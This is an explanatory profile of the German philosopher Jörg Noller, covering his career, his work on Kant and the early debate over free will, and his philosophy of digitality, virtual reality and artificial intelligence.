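# Jörg Noller: German philosopher of freedom and digitality

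## Who is Jörg Noller, and what posts has he held?

Jörg Noller (born 1984) is a German philosopher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU). He began as a scholar of Immanuel Kant and of the dispute over free will among Kant's first readers. Kant, an eighteenth-century philosopher, tied morality to a free will that follows a law it gives itself. Since about 2022 Noller has also written on digital life, including the internet, computer games, virtual reality and artificial intelligence (AI). He holds that AI extends people's purposes and actions, and is neither a mere tool nor an agent in its own right.

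### Studies and degrees

Noller comes from Stuttgart. His LMU Munich staff page, *PD Dr. Jörg Noller*, lists studies in philosophy, literature, history and theology at Tübingen and Munich. In *Noller, Jörg 1984-*, an authority record from IxTheo, a catalogue for theology and religious studies, the keywords for his publications include the sixteenth-century dispute between Erasmus and Luther over whether the human will is free, so he has also drawn on theology in his work on free will.

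He took his doctorate at LMU with a thesis on Kant's concept of autonomy. LMU dates the degree to 2015 and IxTheo to 2014, and neither explains the difference. This is only a guess, but the dates may refer to different steps, since a German doctorate involves an examination and then the publication of the thesis, often in a later year.

Autonomy, in Kant, means giving oneself the law one acts on. Someone who keeps a promise because she judges that anyone in her place ought to keep it is acting autonomously. If she keeps it only because she fears the consequences of breaking it, Kant would call this heteronomy, which means being determined by laws or purposes from outside oneself. He counts her fears and appetites as "outside" because they come from nature rather than her own reason. Noller still works with both terms, and in his papers on AI he extends autonomy to include setting one's own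 purposes. In a 2025 German article, listed with its abstract on the online directory PhilPeople, he connects heteronomy with what Kant called immaturity, the state of leaving one's thinking to others. On his reading of Kant, people bring both conditions on themselves and are responsible for getting out of them.

LMU also lists research stays at the American universities of Notre Dame, Chicago and Pittsburgh, but gives no dates. The German Research Foundation (Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, DFG), Germany's main public funder of academic research, partly funded the stays and has supported much of Noller's work since.

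In 2021 he completed his habilitation with a study of personal life forms, and a book on the subject followed in 2022. The habilitation is a second, larger qualification after the doctorate. It normally requires another book-length piece of research and is the traditional route to a professorship in the German-speaking countries. A scholar who has completed it but holds no chair can carry the title *Privatdozent* (PD), which LMU still gives Noller. The title is a licence to teach and examine independently, but it brings neither a salary nor a claim to a professorship. University of Konstanz's *Wintersemester 2022/23* (2022), a course list from his time there, shows that as a rule only professors, university lecturers, Privatdozenten and staff authorised by the university could hold the larger degree examinations. It lists Noller as an examiner, but without the asterisk for those who could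 also examine for the *Staatsexamen*, the state examination.

### Interim professor at Konstanz and Augsburg

LMU describes Noller as interim professor for practical philosophy and ethics at Konstanz and Augsburg since 2022. In German usage, practical philosophy covers action, ethics and politics. He was at Konstanz first, and the publisher's notice for his book *Digitalität*, which came out on 11 June 2022, already describes him as standing in for a chair of practical philosophy there. By May 2023, when Geiger, Gramelsberger and colleagues recorded an interview published in *Philosophical digitality research* (2024), he was filling in for the chair of ethics at Augsburg.

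An interim professor does the work of a chair for a fixed period while the university has no permanent holder, so neither Konstanz nor Augsburg gave Noller a permanent position. His contracts may have differed in the details, but such posts are broadly the same everywhere. For example, the University of Tübingen (2024) advertised one in practical philosophy, unconnected with Noller, that ran from April 2025 to March 2027. Applicants needed a habilitation or a successfully evaluated junior professorship. The interim professor would teach nine hours a week across the whole of practical philosophy and, as a contract employee, receive the basic salary of the highest professorial grade.

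At Konstanz, Noller also taught the first core course, on the basic concepts of practical philosophy, which every bachelor's student of philosophy had to take. It met four hours a week, with tutorials alongside. He began with actions and reasons for acting, then covered good and evil, the imputation of actions (when an act can count as a particular person's doing), moral self-deception, weakness of will and free will. He finished with what our actions mean "under the conditions of digitality". His seminar on theories of the Enlightenment went from Hume and Montesquieu through Kant to Adorno, Arendt and Habermas, and ended with the question of what a "digital enlightenment" might be. Two years later he had published a book on that subject. In these courses, at least, he treated the digital world as a new setting for older questions about action and freedom rather than as a separate speciality.

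Noller's third commitment is a DFG research project at Leipzig, *Kant's Theory of Error*. According to LMU, he has led it since 2023, while the DFG's own entry dates the project's start to 2022. Noller plans to bring together the remarks on error that Kant scattered across his theory of knowledge, logic, ethics, anthropology and political writings on enlightenment. Many of the relevant passages deal with rationalizing, illusion or lying to oneself without mentioning error, and Noller aims to work out how these relate to one another. He will also look for methods of avoiding error in Kant's idea of common sense. The planned results are a German monograph, with the working title *Kants Theorie des Irrtums*, and an article in English. Noller's earlier article *The Logic of Illusion* (2021) also dealt with Kant on the reasons for error.

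Noller is qualified for a chair and has done the work of one at two universities, but there is no public record of a permanent appointment. This is common in German philosophy, where people with a habilitation outnumber the vacancies. LMU lists him as a researcher and lecturer but does not publish the terms of his employment. There is no public sign of a change of post in 2026.

### The digitality group, its journal and its network

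Noller has done much of his work on digitality with others. He co-founded a working group on the subject within the German philosophical society (DGPhil). By 2023 he was on its leadership team with Sybille Krämer, who was professor of theoretical philosophy at the Free University of Berlin until she retired in 2018, and Gabriele Gramelsberger, who holds a chair in the philosophy of science and technology at RWTH Aachen. Sources also disagree about when the group was founded, with Geiger and colleagues giving 2020 and the DFG giving 2021.

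The same three people edit *Philosophy & Digitality*, with Gramelsberger as editor in chief. The first issue appeared in 2024. Daily Nous' *New Journal* reports that the journal is open access, charges authors nothing, keeps authors and referees anonymous during review, and has DFG support. One of the two comments under that post, signed David Velleman, reads in full: "The word 'digitality' is an abomination."

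Noller then set up a research network called "Philosophy of Digitality" with Karoline Reinhardt of the University of Passau. Most of its members come from the working group. It is one of three DFG networks that LMU credits him with heading. According to University of Passau's *New phenomena of digitalization from a philosophical perspective*, the funding runs from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2027. Grants of this type pay for meetings and joint publications, not professorships. The members study AI and machine learning, virtual reality and digital games, and the internet. They planned a public wiki, a handbook based on it, a blog with podcasts and recordings, and work on the journal. Noller and Reinhardt opened the first meeting, on knowing and acting in digital spaces, at Augsburg in July 2024. The programme, DFG-Netzwerk Philosophie der Digitalität's *1. Netzwerktreffen* (2024), also lists a talk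 by Noller on the first afternoon.

*Philosophy of Digitality*, the DFG project description, links these fields as "phenomena of the lifeworld". The term comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. Husserl meant the everyday world that science and every other purpose presuppose. A physicist, for example, has to find the laboratory, read a dial and talk to a colleague before doing any physics, and no physical theory supplies those abilities. Noller uses the word more loosely, for everyday practice. He told Geiger that digitality is for him "a strongly lifeworld phenomenon", and gave the example of how people use digital media in things they already do. Starting from everyday practice separates him from philosophers who begin with the machinery, such as Gramelsberger.

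Noller and Uta Hauck-Thum also edited *Was ist Digitalität?* ("What is digitality?"), a collection of philosophical and educational essays. It appeared in a series on digitality research that he edits with Krämer and Malte Rehbein, a specialist in digital humanities at Passau. He and Krämer also edited *Was ist digitale Philosophie?* (2024), a volume on the phenomena, forms and methods of digital philosophy.

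### Teaching with digital media

Noller teaches with some of the media he writes about. In 2023 he published a paper in the *Journal of Didactics of Philosophy* on teaching philosophy with YouTube, digital games, argument maps (diagrams of how premises support a conclusion) and digital feedback. His speaker profile on the conference platform Sessionize, *Jörg Noller*, lists several prizes for digital teaching, without their names or years, and a teaching project on artificial intelligence that he runs with ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. Speakers supply these profiles themselves and the platform does not vouch for them, so the prizes are self-reported.

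### The main books

The table leaves out smaller edited volumes and all articles. Most dates come from LMU's list, and the rest come from PhilPeople and the publishers. PhilPeople lists the volume on Kant's early critics under 2021, while LMU lists it under 2022.

| Year | Book | Author or editors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (2nd ed.) | *Die Bestimmung des Willens* | Noller | Individual freedom in Kant and after him |
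| 2019 | *Gründe des Bösen* | Noller | Evil, following Kant, de Sade and Arendt |
| 2020 | *The Concept of Will in Classical German Philosophy* | Kisner and Noller | Essays on the will from Kant to Schopenhauer |
| 2022 | *Kant's Early Critics on Freedom of the Will* | Noller and Walsh | Translated responses to Kant, 1784–1800 |
| 2022 | *Personale Lebensformen* | Noller | The identity, unity and dignity of persons |
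| 2022 | *Digitalität* | Noller | The digital lifeworld |
| 2022 | *The Green and the Blue* | Floridi and Noller | Debate on digital politics |
| 2023 | *Ethik des Anthropozäns* | Noller | Ethics in an age when humans reshape nature |
| 2024 | *Was ist digitale Aufklärung?* | Noller | Kant's idea of enlightenment in digital media |
| 2024 | *Was ist digitale Philosophie?* | Krämer and Noller | Forms and methods of digital philosophy |
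| 2025 | *Kant on Respect (Achtung)* | Noller | Respect in Kant |

Noller's first solo book on a digital subject was *Digitalität* (2022), a 123-page essay. He also continued to work on Kant, with the translations of Kant's early critics coming out the same year and a book on Kant's notion of respect in 2025. Some of his later work belongs to both fields. In the subtitle of his 2024 book on digital enlightenment, he promises a way "with Kant to media maturity", maturity being Kant's word for thinking without someone else's guidance. In a 2025 paper on Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, a major reference work of the French Enlightenment, he treats its cross-references as a kind of hypertext that helped readers think for themselves. In "A Kantian Critique of Artificial Intelligence", published in the *Danish Yearbook of Philosophy* in 2026, he applies the same idea of maturity to AI and asks whether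 people who let it mediate more and more of their thinking are giving up some of their rational autonomy.

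## What did his early work on Kant say about free will?

Noller's *Die Bestimmung des Willens* (2016), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, takes up a problem that Kant left to his first readers. Kant tied freedom so closely to morality that it is hard to see how anyone could freely do wrong, and therefore how anyone could deserve blame.

### The problem of the free immoral act

Most people would say that a merchant who sells a lame horse as sound, because he wants the money, lies freely and is to blame. Kant wanted to say so too. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he argued that we can hold a person responsible only if that person can begin an act without an earlier cause that forces it. He called this power absolute spontaneity and based imputability on it, which means counting an act as a person's own free deed. Every event in nature has an earlier cause, so Kant placed freedom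 outside time, in an "intelligible" world that we can think about but never experience. On this view, the merchant's debts and upbringing are among the causes of his lie, but he can still be its free author when considered apart from how he appears in time.

This defines a free will only by what it is independent of. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) Kant went on to ask what freedom is in positive terms. Imhof and Noller (2021) set out his answer in *Kants Freiheitsbegriff (1786–1800)*, a German edition of texts from the debate. A will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws. A will without a law would be mere whim, which Kant dismissed as an absurdity. A will that followed the laws of nature would not be free. A free will must therefore follow a law that reason gives itself, which for Kant is the moral law. He concluded that "a free will and a will under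 moral laws" are the same thing. In *Die idealistische Kritik des Willens*, Dorschel (1992) rejects this claim in favour of freedom as choice.

The merchant's lie does not follow the moral law. He lied for money, which makes it a case of heteronomy. If only willing that follows the moral law is free, he was not free when he lied, and we cannot hold him responsible for the lie. We could still credit an honest merchant for his honesty.

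Kant's sentence may mean only that a free will is answerable to morality, as a citizen is answerable to the law even while breaking it. But in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he also described freedom as the will's independence from everything except the moral law, and it is difficult to see how the lying merchant could be free in that sense.

### Schmid's fatalism and Reinhold's reply

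Carl Christian Erhard Schmid, an early follower of Kant, accepted the consequence. In 1790 he argued that an act is free and imputable only when it comes from reason's own activity, and that immoral acts happen when feelings and desires hold reason back. He called his view "intelligible fatalism" because he thought causes outside time fix everything people do. He had support from Johann August Heinrich Ulrich, a professor at Jena, who wrote in 1788 that there is "absolutely no middle path between necessity and chance". Cabezas (2025) writes in *Kant on Freedom of the Will* that Schmid thought no reasonable person had doubted this. On Schmid's view, the merchant's greed got in the way of his reason, and he could not have done otherwise.

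Karl Leonhard Reinhold gave the opposite answer. He had made his name with letters on Kant's philosophy, which began to appear in a literary journal in 1786 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Leonhard Reinhold*). As late as 1789 he still counted only moral action as absolutely free, but by 1792 he had changed his mind. On his new theory, which Walsh (2020) explains in *The Fact of Freedom*, everyone has a selfish drive, which aims at pleasure, and an unselfish drive, which expresses the moral law. These drives give a person occasions to act, but neither determines what she does. Her decision makes one of them the ground on which she acts. Freedom of the will is this capacity to choose for or against the moral law. The merchant's lie is therefore his own, because he wanted the money, knew that he ought to tell the truth, and chose the money.

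In *Drive, Will, and Reason*, Noller reads Reinhold's two drives as a response to an ambivalence in Kant. For Kant, a drive belongs to nature and is heteronomous, while the driving force behind moral action comes from pure reason. Reinhold treats both drives as driving forces of the will, so desire and duty become options for the same person.

Reinhold also argued against Schmid, and Walsh reconstructs his argument as a reduction to absurdity. If people are free only when they obey the moral law, then the merchant lied because greed blocked his reason. An honest merchant, in turn, tells the truth only because nothing blocks his reason, which works automatically, so he deserves no more credit than the liar deserves blame. Yet both men know that the moral law binds them, and a law can bind only those who are responsible for keeping it. So people must also be free to break it. Walsh admits that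 Reinhold seems to presuppose this link between obligation and responsibility. A fatalist could reject it, but would then have to explain what an obligation is if nobody is responsible for meeting it.

### Kant's distinction between Wille and Willkür

Meanwhile Kant had refined his own view. In his 1793 book on religion, he held that a desire can move a free person to act only once that person has taken it up into a maxim, a general rule for his own conduct. So the merchant lies because he has adopted something like the rule that he will lie when it is profitable, not simply because greed pushes him to.

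In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguished two capacities. *Wille*, the will in a narrow sense, gives the moral law. *Willkür*, the power of choice, adopts maxims and carries them out. Only *Willkür* can be free. *Wille* is neither free nor unfree, because it gives the law but does not act. When the merchant's *Willkür* adopts the lie, his *Wille* still forbids it.

Despite this apparent concession to Reinhold, Kant refused to define freedom as the capacity to choose for or against the law. He granted that people do choose against it, but he held that freedom is an ability and that departing from reason is a failure of that ability, much as getting a sum wrong is a failure of the ability to add. Reinhold replied the same year that if *Willkür* is not a capacity to choose immoral maxims, Kant is left with Schmid's fatalism. Cabezas points out how much Reinhold's position had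 changed. In 1794 he had defended Kant against Schmid, insisting that Schmid's idea of morality departed entirely from Kant's, but three years later he thought Kant's theory also led to fatalism.

### What explains the choice?

Reinhold's definition keeps the merchant responsible for his lie but makes his choice hard to explain. A second merchant could have the same debts, the same wish for money and the same knowledge of his duty, and still tell the truth. Reason cannot account for the difference, since both men know what they ought to do. Their desires are also the same, and if a stronger desire had decided the matter, Schmid would be right. Reinhold answered that the ground of a free act is freedom itself. Explanation may have to stop there, but this answer doesn't explain why one man lied and the other did not.

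The worry is older than Kant. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and he mocked the idea of a power to act without grounds. Christian August Crusius replied that a cause can be sufficient without being determining. The will is enough to produce an act, but it could have produced a different one in the same circumstances. Imhof and Noller place Kant's theory between these two positions and find the same difficulty in recent philosophy. Roderick Chisholm argued that a responsible person is an unmoved mover, who causes her acts without being caused to do so. He accepted that no set of facts about her desires and beliefs would then imply what she will do. Imhof and Noller object that this account shrinks the agent to a point that nobody can grasp, and so puts the individual person at risk. The philosopher Robert Kane requires that a free act trace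 back to the agent alone and that reasons make it intelligible, and these two requirements conflict in Chisholm's theory. The merchant's lie has to start with him, but it also has to make sense as something that this man, with these debts, would do.

### Where Noller stands

Noller agrees with Reinhold that Kant's theory has trouble explaining how immoral acts can be imputed to the people who commit them. In *Practical reason is not the will* (2019), he reconstructs this problem, which he calls Reinhold's dilemma, and presents the sharp separation of reason from will as Reinhold's solution. He also connects Reinhold's idea of individual freedom with recent theories of how people determine their own willing.

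Noller has also defended Reinhold, who said that we know of our freedom through "facts of consciousness". Several scholars have objected that this turns Kant's moral philosophy into psychology, and Walsh names Noller as one of two exceptions. In the first edition of his book, Noller argued that Reinhold's theory concerns the whole use of freedom, and that an account of the will in terms of drives need not be mere moral psychology.

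Noller disagrees with Reinhold about who makes the choice. Reinhold described the decision as an act of "the person in us". Günter Zöller, a Kant scholar, suspects a homunculus here, a little man inside the merchant who weighs greed against duty and whose own decision would need another little man inside him. Noller repeats this objection. Walsh replies that the phrase may mean only that a person has to be conscious of desire and duty to decide between them. Walsh also agrees with Daniel Breazeale that no regress follows, because Reinhold treats the free act as a first cause. This stops the regress but doesn't make the choice easier to understand, since a first cause with no further ground is what Leibniz found absurd.

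In *Obscuring Reason* (2023), Noller uses Kant's notion of rationalizing (*Vernünfteln*) to explain the reasons behind immoral acts. To rationalize is to misuse reason to construct a viewpoint from which the moral law no longer seems to bind us absolutely. The merchant might tell himself that every dealer exaggerates, or that the buyer should have looked at the horse's legs. Because he is misusing his own reason, we can hold him responsible for the result. Noller adds three techniques from Johann Gottlieb Fichte, which he calls abstraction, delaying and downgrading. On a plausible reading, the merchant could avoid thinking about the rule against lying, resolve to be honest once he has paid his debts, or treat honesty as no more than good advice.

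This improves on Reinhold because it shows how someone who knows better can give himself reasons to lie. But it does not explain why this merchant began to rationalize when the other did not. Noller accepts that limit and holds that we cannot know the original ground of evil. *Who is Rationalising?* also points out that even an abuse of reason can lead to a true conclusion. The buyer, for example, may really have been careless. We can therefore never tell from a single judgement that someone is rationalizing, and have to look for patterns.

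Some scholars think that Kant needs no such rescue. Bojanowski argues that Kant's concept of autonomy survives the case of evil acts, and that we could not speak of morally evil acts without it, presumably because only a being who can give itself the moral law can violate it. Noller can accept this and still ask how the violation comes about. In *The Fate of Choice* (2024), his English book on the debate, he asks whether we are free to act immorally "and if so, how exactly". Its last chapters deal with Salomon Maimon's case against Reinhold, then with Friedrich Schiller and F. W. J. Schelling, whom Noller presents as compatibilists who try to reconcile freedom with nature. The order suggests that he does not regard bare choice as a complete account of freedom.

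### The texts in English

English readers had little access to this debate before Noller and John Walsh published *Kant's Early Critics on Freedom of the Will*. Heide (2024), reviewing the volume, counts eighteen works, many of them in English for the first time. They include texts by little-known writers such as Hermann Andreas Pistorius and Leonhard Creuzer, as well as by Reinhold, Fichte and Schelling. Cabezas particularly welcomes having Reinhold's texts of 1794 and 1797 together, since they show how he went from defending Kant to criticizing him.

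The lesser-known authors raised objections that still matter. Pistorius noticed that Kant placed freedom outside time but defined it as the power to begin a new state, and beginning something seems to involve time. Karl Heinrich Heydenreich tried to avoid this problem by dropping the word "beginning" and speaking only of new states. Cabezas replies that a new state is one that did not exist before, so the definition still involves time. Creuzer was satisfied with neither Schmid nor Reinhold and became a sceptic, since he could not reconcile what theoretical and practical reason each allow about freedom. Fichte answered him by distinguishing the activity of determining oneself from the will that results, and argued that only the resulting will, as it appears in experience, needs a sufficient reason.

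*The Concept of Will in Classical German Philosophy*, which Noller edited with Manja Kisner, continues this history up to Schopenhauer. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, its thirteen essays discuss how the concept of will changed. Kant had identified the will with pure practical reason, while Fichte, following Reinhold, brought the originally biological idea of a drive into ethics. Walsh's defence of Reinhold, including his disagreement with Noller over the homunculus, first appeared in this volume.

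### Persons and respect

If the person chooses, and not a little man inside her, we need to know what a person is. Noller took up that question in *Personale Lebensformen* ("Personal life forms", 2022), whose subtitle, as LMU Munich gives it, names the identity, unity and dignity of persons. All three bear on imputability. We can blame the merchant next year only if he is still the same person who lied. His greed and his sense of duty must also belong to one agent. Gerold Prauss, another Kant scholar, had objected that Reinhold's account doesn't give the person this unity, because it identifies the person sometimes with practical reason and sometimes with the will. Kant bases dignity on the capacity for autonomy, which the merchant keeps even when he lies.

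In *Kant on Respect (Achtung)* (2025), Noller asks how the moral law can move anyone to act. Kant's answer was respect, a feeling that, as *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect* (2022) quotes him, signifies the consciousness that my will is subordinate to a law. If a feeling moves an honest merchant, his honesty looks heteronomous, but it is not obvious how a thought alone could move him. "Intellectualists" hold that recognising the law's authority is enough to motivate us, while "affectivists" hold that the feeling motivates us. Noller argues that both are right. On his "volitional" account, which Rigolli (2026) sets out in *Kant and the Puzzle of Respect*, respect is an emotion that joins judgement, feeling and motivation, and in it the will recognises the moral law as its own.

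The lying merchant is a test case for this account too. He may feel respect for the law, perhaps as a pang of conscience, and still lie. According to Rigolli, Noller rejects the "determinist" reading, on which respect is enough to produce moral action. He thinks respect is necessary for moral action but leaves the choice open, so people are responsible whether they act from respect or self-conceit. He thus keeps Reinhold's main point within a reading of Kant. A rival view in *Kant on Moral Respect* identifies respect with the will's determination by the law. If that is right, it is hard to see how the merchant could feel respect and still lie.

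Rigolli thinks Noller has solved the puzzle of respect. Noller at least explains well how reason can move us through a feeling without making us heteronomous. But if respect leaves the choice open, it cannot explain why one merchant lies and the other does not. Noller allows, though, that people can influence how they respond to the law. In his reading, respect is not itself a duty, because duties depend on it, but we have a duty to cultivate it in ourselves and encourage it in others through education.

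## What does he mean by digitality and virtual reality?

By 2019, when he was still publishing mainly on Kant, freedom and evil, Noller had begun to ask what kind of reality people deal with online. He distinguishes digitalization from digitality. Digitalization is the technical process, such as a bank replacing its ledgers with a database or a town laying fibre-optic cable. Digitality is what that process becomes once it is a meaningful part of everyday life, or, as he puts it in *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* (2022), "the qualitative, lifeworldly side of digitization". For example, friends who split a restaurant bill by phone see it as settling up, and forgetting to pay is as rude as it would be with cash.

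*Zur Einführung*, the introduction to the collection Noller edited with Hauck-Thum, credits the groundwork for the distinction to Felix Stalder, who wrote *Kultur der Digitalität* (2016) from the perspective of cultural studies. Noller adds a claim about what exists. According to Gregor Bös's 2023 review of *Digitalität* in *Phenomenological Reviews*, Noller compares digitality to life, which emerges from chemical processes but cannot be fully described in chemical terms. Digital objects are likewise supposed to have effects that we cannot reduce to the underlying technology. Bös points out that this raises an old problem about causes. If the electrical events in phones and servers are enough to produce everything that happens, it is unclear what the digital level contributes. Noller's short book doesn't address this problem.

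His three main examples are the internet, AI, and computer games together with virtual reality. They overlap, as when people play online against each other and against AI opponents. In *Rezension*, a 2022 review for the journal *Medienimpulse*, Christian Zolles quotes Noller's view that such media change both reality itself and our understanding of it.

Noller says he studies digitality and virtual reality because of their effect on daily life, which he writes "calls for a genuinely philosophical analysis". In the 2023 conversation published by Geiger and colleagues, he also raised a concern about autonomy, because people may come to depend on media that do so much out of sight, even though these media also give them more options. He does not seem to have said publicly what drew him personally from Kant to these subjects.

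### Three definitions of the digital

Noller's closest collaborators define the digital differently. In the same conversation, Gabriele Gramelsberger counted only computer-controlled technology as digital. Following Claude Shannon, who published a mathematical theory of communication in 1948, she ties the digital to what we can quantify, with or without ones and zeros.

For Sybille Krämer, people produce something digital whenever they break a continuum into separate units that they can code and recombine. The alphabet does this to the stream of speech, so she finds an "embryonic digitality" long before the computer. Noller placed himself between Krämer and Gramelsberger. Like Gramelsberger, he has new media in mind, but he starts from everyday practice.

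Gramelsberger would call a novel on an e-reader digital because a computer displays it. Krämer would say the printed edition was already digital in embryo, because it consists of letters. Noller would ask what people do with it, for instance whether they read differently now that they can see which lines strangers have underlined.

They disagree because they want to explain different things. Gramelsberger wants to understand and criticise the methods machines use to solve problems. Krämer wants a concept that also covers the history of writing and calculating. Noller wants to describe a change in how people live. His definition suits that aim, but it doesn't clearly separate digitality from technology. A practice can be more or less a part of someone's life, so the same payment app may belong to digitality for a student but be mere technology for her grandfather, who pays in cash.

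### From simulation to virtual reality

Noller uses "virtual reality" to mean a reality of its own kind that achieves a purpose by digital means, whereas most people use the term for a headset and a computer-generated scene. He contrasts virtual reality with simulation, which copies a model. A flight simulator, for example, is good if it behaves like the aircraft. A trainee can crash it without anyone dying, and she learns from it because it represents a real cockpit.

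Noller calls the transition from simulation to virtual reality "virtualization". A process begins by imitating something that already exists. Then the imitation matters less and the process produces more that is its own. In the end it shares only its model's purpose and causal role, and none of its structure.

A university seminar can go through all of this. When it first moves online, the teacher copies the classroom. Everyone meets at the usual hour, faces appear in rows, and students click a picture of a hand to speak. Then the seminar becomes less like a classroom. Students argue in the chat while someone else is talking, and the teacher sorts forty people into groups in a second. Eventually the class may drop the meeting and argue for a week in the margins of a shared text. The students still give each other reasons, change their minds and earn credits, so on Noller's account this is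 a real seminar and no longer an imitation of one, even though it doesn't resemble a classroom.

Noller's own example is money. Coins and notes tied a means of exchange to a physical object, and digital banking fills the same economic role without needing that object. Money fits the sequence less well than the seminar does, since bank transfers were never designed to imitate coins. Noller's theory therefore seems to depend on shared purpose and effects, which imitation is just one common way to achieve.

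Krämer objected that the virtual remains tied to matter, and that everyone online depends on "the umbilical cord of electricity". Noller agreed and gave the example of a banknote, whose value is real although it depends on paper. The example shows that something can be both virtual and material, but it doesn't address her other complaint, that people too rarely consider the resources computing consumes.

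Fiction is harder to separate from virtual reality. Noller distinguishes the two by pointing out that virtual events change things outside the virtual world, but Bös replies that fiction does this too, since some readers of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* harmed themselves. Bös finds a better criterion in Noller's remarks on computer games. A game is fiction or simulation when it has one player and becomes virtual reality when it connects several.

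This repair creates a difficulty for AI, which Noller also classes as virtual reality, though he denies that it is an agent. A person alone with a chatbot would then be like someone playing a single-player game. Noller could reply that the chatbot connects her with all the people whose writing it was trained on, though they cannot answer her as other players could.

By contrast, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that even the objects in a perfect simulation would be real. Noller discusses the book in *Realität, Simulation und Virtualität* (2024), a survey of recent literature in which he concludes that philosophy has taken a "digital turn" in both its content and its form.

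### The disagreement with Catrin Misselhorn

Noller applies these ideas to AI in *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity*, a response to two books by the German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. The article first appeared in February 2024, in the Spring 2022 issue of the journal *Existenz*. Misselhorn works on machine ethics, the study of whether and how to build machines that make moral decisions themselves. She rejects the idea of a coming superintelligence with consciousness and free will, but thinks engineers can equip machines to make moral decisions and act on them "in a functional sense". This means roughly that something in the machine plays the role that moral judgement plays in us.

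Noller agrees with Misselhorn that AI is more than a tool and less than a second kind of person. Misselhorn looks for this middle position in the abilities of individual machines, such as war robots and self-driving cars, and Noller thinks this makes it tempting to treat the robot as a quasi-subject. He prefers to look at the processes that guide the machines, which he treats as modular functions that do not exist apart from the people who set goals for them. With a self-driving car, Misselhorn's approach leads us to ask whether the car can weigh a cyclist's safety against its passenger's, while Noller's leads us to ask how the route-finding, the data from other drivers and the passenger's wish to get to work combine into a journey.

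Noller calls his approach "interobjective". The word comes from the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui, who uses it in a purely technical sense that he contrasts with relations between people. Noller applies it to human life. In *Interobjektivität*, an abstract for a 2019 conference in Munich, he had already proposed that digital objects are closely networked with each other and also include the person who knows or produces them. For example, a list of recommended videos consists of links to other things and is shaped by the viewer's past choices, whereas a chair stays the same whoever looks at it.

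Noller denies that machines are autonomous, because they do not freely choose their purposes. Programmers and users supply these from outside, so machines act heteronomously. He allows that we could call them "hypothetically autonomous". He doesn't explain the phrase, but it recalls Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which apply only if we have a certain goal. For example, a self-driving car can choose lanes once a passenger has chosen a destination.

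Bös asks what sort of limit this is. Noller might mean that law and ethics forbid machines to set their own purposes, that present machines cannot do so, or that no machine ever could. He seems to mean the last, but Bös finds no support for it in *Digitalität* beyond a polemical 1988 quotation from Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI. The article repeats the claim without settling the matter.

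Noller also describes AI itself as virtual reality. Artificial neural networks began as rough models of the brain, which made them simulations. Engineers then developed them away from that model, and Noller holds that AI now realizes intelligence "in its own causal way". He concludes that the contrast between weak AI, which simulates intelligence, and strong AI, which really has it, loses its meaning once AI belongs to the lifeworld. Bös calls this reading of the contrast idiosyncratic, because he takes it to concern how general a system's abilities are. Noller's reading has more support than Bös allows, since it is close to what John Searle meant when he introduced the terms in 1980. It is less clear that the contrast loses its meaning, because someone who confides in a chatbot every evening has made it part of her lifeworld and may still want to know whether it understands her.

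The two philosophers also differ over emotions. Misselhorn groups them with moods, sentiments and character traits as affective phenomena. Noller separates them sharply from mere affects, because he thinks emotions last and involve self-consciousness. He gives anger as an example of a momentary affect, which is odd, since people can stay angry for years and with good reason. He suggests that if AI extends the self, the emotions it detects and reflects back can become a form of self-awareness. This might be true of a mood diary someone keeps on her own phone, but not of an employer's camera that rates how cheerful the staff look. Noller quotes Misselhorn's warning that emotional AI threatens intimacy as well as privacy, but his proposal addresses it only for people who control the system themselves.

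### Do data and algorithms work like intuitions and concepts?

In the same article Noller compares machine learning with Kant's theory of knowledge. Kant held that to know objects we need both intuitions, which give us particular things through the senses, and concepts, which let us think of them as things of a certain kind. Noller applies this to AI, writing that "data-based intuitions without algorithmic concepts are blind", while the algorithms are empty without data.

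The comparison is right that algorithms and data depend on each other. A learning algorithm needs photographs to learn to recognise a cat, and a hard drive full of photographs cannot recognise one without an algorithm. But the comparison starts to fail beyond that because, unlike Kant's intuitions, data have usually been conceptualised by people already. Someone labelled the photographs "cat", and a collection of texts consists of words. Noller stresses that human beings enter the database in this way.

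The other half of the comparison is no better. A learning algorithm is a procedure for finding patterns, and anything resembling a concept of a cat comes from the data, only after training. Kant thought that we form ordinary concepts like "cat" from experience, but that the most basic ones, such as cause and substance, cannot come from it. Machine learning looks more like the empiricism he argued against. Kant also thought that intuitions and concepts yield knowledge only when a single self-conscious subject can combine them, and Noller denies that AI is a subject. Noller could say that the human user does the combining, which would fit his view of AI as an extension of people. But then the comparison describes the user's knowledge and explains little about the machine.

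Noller's related claim that AI can make "determining" but not "reflective" judgements has a similar weakness. In determining judgement we apply a given rule to a case, while in reflective judgement we have only the case and must look for the rule. Yet a program that sorts unlabelled photographs into groups seems to go from cases to a rule. To keep his distinction, Noller would have to say that reflective judgement takes more than finding a pattern, perhaps an ability to ask whether the pattern makes sense.

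### Kant's idea of enlightenment in digital life

Noller takes his standard for living well with digital media from Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment. Kant blames people for their immaturity when they have the intelligence to think for themselves but lack the courage. His examples include letting a book replace one's own thinking and letting a doctor decide what one eats. He calls "statutes and formulas" mechanical tools that keep people shackled to their immaturity.

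Noller applies the warning to algorithms. A person who reads whatever a news feed shows her is following a formula that someone else wrote, often to make money, and Noller counts this as heteronomy. But the warning can't extend to every formula. A nurse who works out a dose with a formula she understands is using her own reason, and guessing would be reckless. So the danger is following an algorithm without thinking about it, or letting it serve someone else's ends at one's own expense.

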